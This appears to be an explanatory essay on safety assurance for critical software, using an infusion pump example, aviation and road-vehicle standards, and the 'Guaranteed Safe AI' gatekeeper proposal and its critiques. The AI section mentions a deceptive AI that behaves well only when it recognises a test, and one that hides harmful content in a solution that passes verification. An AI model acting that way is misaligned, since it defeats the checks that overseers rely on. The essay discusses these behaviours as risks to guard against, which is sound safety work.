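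Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as the aviation target. Random tests that imitate real use can measure failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000, and Rushby cites a calculation that testing for the aviation target could take 114,000 years. Standards for critical software therefore concentrate on correctness. DO-178B, the aviation software standard at the time, set 65 objectives for software at the second-highest level and 66 for software at the highest. Rushby doubts that the one extra objective, a stricter kind of test coverage, could explain why regulators accept the highest level for failures that must be a hundred times rarer.

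His solution uses an idea from the software reliability researcher Bev Littlewood. Software is perfect if it will never fail, however long people use it. An assessor cannot be sure that a program is perfect but can estimate the probability that it isn't. Since perfect software never fails:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect)

A proof lowers the first factor, though not to zero. Rushby suggests allowing a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the formal statements do not mean what people think, a similar chance that the proof leaves gaps in what it covers, and a chance of 1 in 100,000 or less that the verification tools are faulty. These add up to about 2 in 10,000.

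Rushby bases these figures on his experience and judgement. The first looks optimistic for ordinary verified software, since Goldweber and colleagues found ten specification faults in six verified systems. Rushby means it for small backup programs whose specifications have been tested hard, and an assessor should still ask for the test results before accepting it.

He also leaves out mistaken requirements, although he calls them the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. He reasons that the requirements for a small backup program come directly from the safety case, so a mistake in them discredits the whole system and not just the proof. Leaving them out makes sense when judging a proof, but a hospital judging a pump has to include the risk that its requirements are wrong.

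### A one per cent doubt

Suppose an assessor sees a 1 per cent chance that the pump's specification is dangerously wrong. If it is, the pump will seriously harm a patient about once in 10,000 hours. Even if the proof has removed every other doubt, the risk is:

0.01 × 1/10,000 per hour = 1/1,000,000 per hour

This figure is a thousand times the aviation target. A better proof that the program meets the specification would not change the figure, because both numbers concern the specification.

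The average does not show how the harm would be distributed. If 10,000 pumps each run for 1,000 hours a year, they run for 10 million hours in total, and the average is ten injuries a year. But because every pump has the same specification, there is a 99 per cent chance that they injure nobody and a 1 per cent chance that they injure about 1,000 people in the first year, unless someone notices and withdraws them.

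More information can reduce the 1 per cent. Imagine a trial in which 50 pumps run for 1,000 hours each and harm nobody. If the specification were wrong, the trial should have produced about five injuries, and the chance of seeing none would be only 0.67 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the doubt falls to:

(0.01 × 0.0067) / (0.01 × 0.0067 + 0.99) ≈ 0.00007

The risk is then about 7 in a billion per hour. However, the trial works only for a mistake that would cause harm fairly often. If a wrong specification would cause harm once in a million hours, the same trial would reduce the doubt only from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent. The trial could also injure five people before it produced a result, which is a good reason to start with simulated patients.

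An independent safeguard can help more. If the clamp fails to close one time in 1,000, and its failures are unrelated to the mistake in the specification, the original risk falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. But if the clamp takes its limit from the same faulty specification, it may not reduce the risk at all.

Rushby recommends pairing a complex program that does the work with a simple, verified one that watches for danger. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that an assessor cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two programs, because both may fail on the same difficult cases. But Rushby and Littlewood showed that the assessor can multiply the complex program's failure rate by the probability that the verified one is imperfect. This works because a perfect program handles the difficult cases too, and the assessor assumes that an imperfect one always fails. If both figures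 are 1 in 10,000, the pair fails on about 1 occasion in 100 million.

The assessor must still add the chance of a shared mistake, such as a hazard missing from the analysis behind both programs. That chance can be larger than the product, as it was for a shared fault in the three voting computers.

The aviation target is not necessarily right for a pump. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, while a faulty pump usually harms one patient at a time. The hospital also has to consider what it would do without the pump. If nurses giving injections by hand made a serious mistake once per 100,000 patient-hours, a pump with a risk of 1 in a million would be a large improvement.

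### How standards divide the questions

The Overarching Properties are three properties that an international working group proposed as a sufficient basis for approving aircraft systems. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, explain them:

- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete, judged against what the people with a stake in it want. Their wishes include the constraints from the safety assessment and the law.
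- **Correctness:** the finished system does what the description says under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** nothing in the system that goes beyond the description has an unacceptable effect.

A program proof mainly supports correctness, but does not fully establish it. Correctness has to hold under foreseeable conditions, including known abnormal ones, so a proof that assumes memory never fails establishes only part of it. Innocuity, or harmlessness, would cover a service mode that lets a technician run the pump's motor at full speed. If the specification doesn't include that mode, a proof about the dose calculation may not cover it either.

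Daw and Holloway list a case study that shows why the separation is useful. The assessors of a neural network that monitored the health of an aircraft battery established innocuity, but they could not fully demonstrate intent or correctness because they could not show that their data represented real conditions. A single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would not have shown which properties they had established.

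The Overarching Properties let their users assume, without having to justify it, that the stakeholders know enough to say what they want. Many accidents begin where that assumption is wrong. A safety assessment must exist and cover the whole system, but it also falls outside the properties. An argument could therefore satisfy all three while relying on a hazard analysis that missed the fatal case. Holloway's *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, which defines the properties, states that it is not official guidance.

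ISO 21448 is a road vehicle standard published in full in 2022, replacing a preliminary version from 2019. It covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, whether from an insufficient specification, the limits of a sensor or algorithm, or foreseeable misuse. A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 addresses events like the Cruise car pulling over with a woman underneath it. Daw and Holloway match the standard with innocuity, but intent seems closer, since the harm comes from a function the designers wanted.

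DO-333 has a narrower scope. This 2011 supplement to DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, lets developers of aircraft software use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. They must justify their assumptions and show that their method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as proved when it might be false. They must still run some tests on the target computer.

| Question | Overarching Properties | ISO 21448 | DO-333 with DO-178C |
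|---|---|---|---|
| Is the intended behaviour safe? | Intent, using a separate safety assessment | Main subject | Left mostly to a separate safety assessment |
| Does the software do what was intended? | Correctness | Covered mostly by other standards | Main subject |
| Could anything extra do harm? | Innocuity | Not a separate question | Developers look for code that no requirement calls for |

A certificate under DO-333 and DO-178C is therefore good evidence for claim 3 in the pump's case, and says little about claim 1.

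### "Guaranteed safe AI"

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using the same kind of argument for powerful AI systems. They consider testing inadequate for such systems, because testers can miss serious failures and a deceptive system might behave well only while it recognises a test. Their proposal has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
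- **Safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a tool that proves that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

In Michael Jackson's terms, the world model is W, and the safety specification is closer to R than to S because it describes effects in the world. The proposal is therefore more ambitious than ordinary program verification, which usually shows only that a program satisfies S.

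The AI system itself can remain impossible to understand. It proposes an action, and a "gatekeeper" lets the action through only if it comes with a valid proof. For a self-driving car, the safety specification might be a book of traffic rules, and the world model would include other road users and the weather. Dalrymple and colleagues would add runtime monitors to check the model's assumptions and a backup system to take over if an assumption fails.

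#### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that we have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules for physics, chemistry or biology. Even with such rules, he writes, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state. Any guarantee would then apply to a simplified picture of the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. By their formula, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Long plans therefore need a very small ε. With ε at 1 in 1,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000.

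Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the proposal, adds in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be true without being exact. For example, knowing only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough to prove that something with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. The cautious car controller relied on the same idea and had the same drawback, which is that a model loose enough to be true may rule out most useful actions.

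Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system that could carry out complicated plans against humanity would need one. This does not follow, because the system's model might be buried in a network that nobody can read, and they themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and understandable. A guarantee also has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

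Proponents' best argument for using a world model is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets people inspect them. The seL4 developers defend their list of assumptions similarly. This is a good reason to write a world model, but it isn't evidence that the model is true.

#### Can anyone specify harm?

A safety specification for a chatbot might forbid harmful advice, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to formalise. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimises for it.

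Harm is hard to specify even for software. A commenter on Dickson's post asks how anyone could prove that a program will never send a series of harmless-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. The proof would have to cover every system the program might reach.

Ammann answers that a specification need not capture everything people value. It can list the states to avoid in one setting, such as an overloaded power line in an electricity grid. For the risk of AI-designed viruses, she suggests rejecting any design that contains a protein that could let the virus enter a human cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is far easier than simulating a human body, but it checks only for infection, so it could miss DNA that harms people by coding for a poison.

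A dishonest AI system might also hide something harmful in a solution that passes the check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that only one solution meets the specification, which is the property DafnyCert tests for. The system could then only give that solution or none at all.

She accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had turned down an offer to be a co-author, objects in the comments on her post that advocates use closed, well-understood settings to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite the dangers of general AI to show that they are important. This is the most serious objection, since a safe grid controller does not restrain a general-purpose system running elsewhere. His claim that monitors would be pointless if the guarantee were real is less convincing, because the guarantee depends on the world model,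 which the monitors check.

#### The ARIA programme in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and Ammann has since taken over. The programme originally aimed to demonstrate a gatekeeper in settings such as energy networks and clinical trials, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind one.

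The plan has changed a great deal. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop selecting a team to build specialised AI, because ordinary AI models were likely to gain the necessary skills soon. The £18 million for that work went to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, was that it could no longer assume that high-risk AI could be kept from open release.

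Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with verified software for critical systems. Physical systems remain a later goal, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is inviting teams to build security-critical components in eight-week cycles while a separate team attacks those components.

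ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and does not concede that Dickson was right. But the programme has moved to the area where a world model is easiest to write, and it has not yet shown a gatekeeper controlling a powerful AI system in the physical world. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, Ammann expects trust to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

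### When to reopen the decision

An assurance case applies to one system in one setting. When something changes, the case shows which claims to look at again:

| Change | Claims to re-examine | What happens to the program proof |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital moves the pumps to a children's ward | 1, 4 and 5, because the safe dose and the staff's habits differ | It still holds, but the limit may now be dangerous |
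| The maker reuses the program in a pump with a wider syringe | 2, 4 and 5, because each turn of the motor delivers more drug | It still holds if the code is identical |
| The maker fits a different processor | 3, 4 and 5, because the compiler, drivers and memory may differ | It holds only if it covers the new processor |
| A monitor reports more flow than the model allows | 4 first, then every claim that used the failed assumption | It still holds, but nobody can rely on its conclusion until they find the cause |

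In three of the four cases, the proof would succeed again if engineers reran it, and they would learn nothing from it. The same could have happened with the software that Ariane 5 reused from Ariane 4.

The surroundings can also change without anyone deciding to change them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, those miles no longer show that the car is safe. The hospital should therefore name someone to review the assumptions at fixed intervals, even if nobody has reported a problem.

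Rushby writes that any failure in final testing calls the assurance of the whole system into question. Once a program has failed because of a fault in it, the probability that it was imperfect is 1. Correcting the fault does not restore the earlier estimate of that probability, because whatever let the fault through may have let others through too. The developers also have to find out which claim was false and why the evidence for it looked good.

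Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. A hospital could put an expiry date on its approval of the pump, but the pump should not stop mid-infusion when that date arrives. It could finish the treatment and then block any new one.
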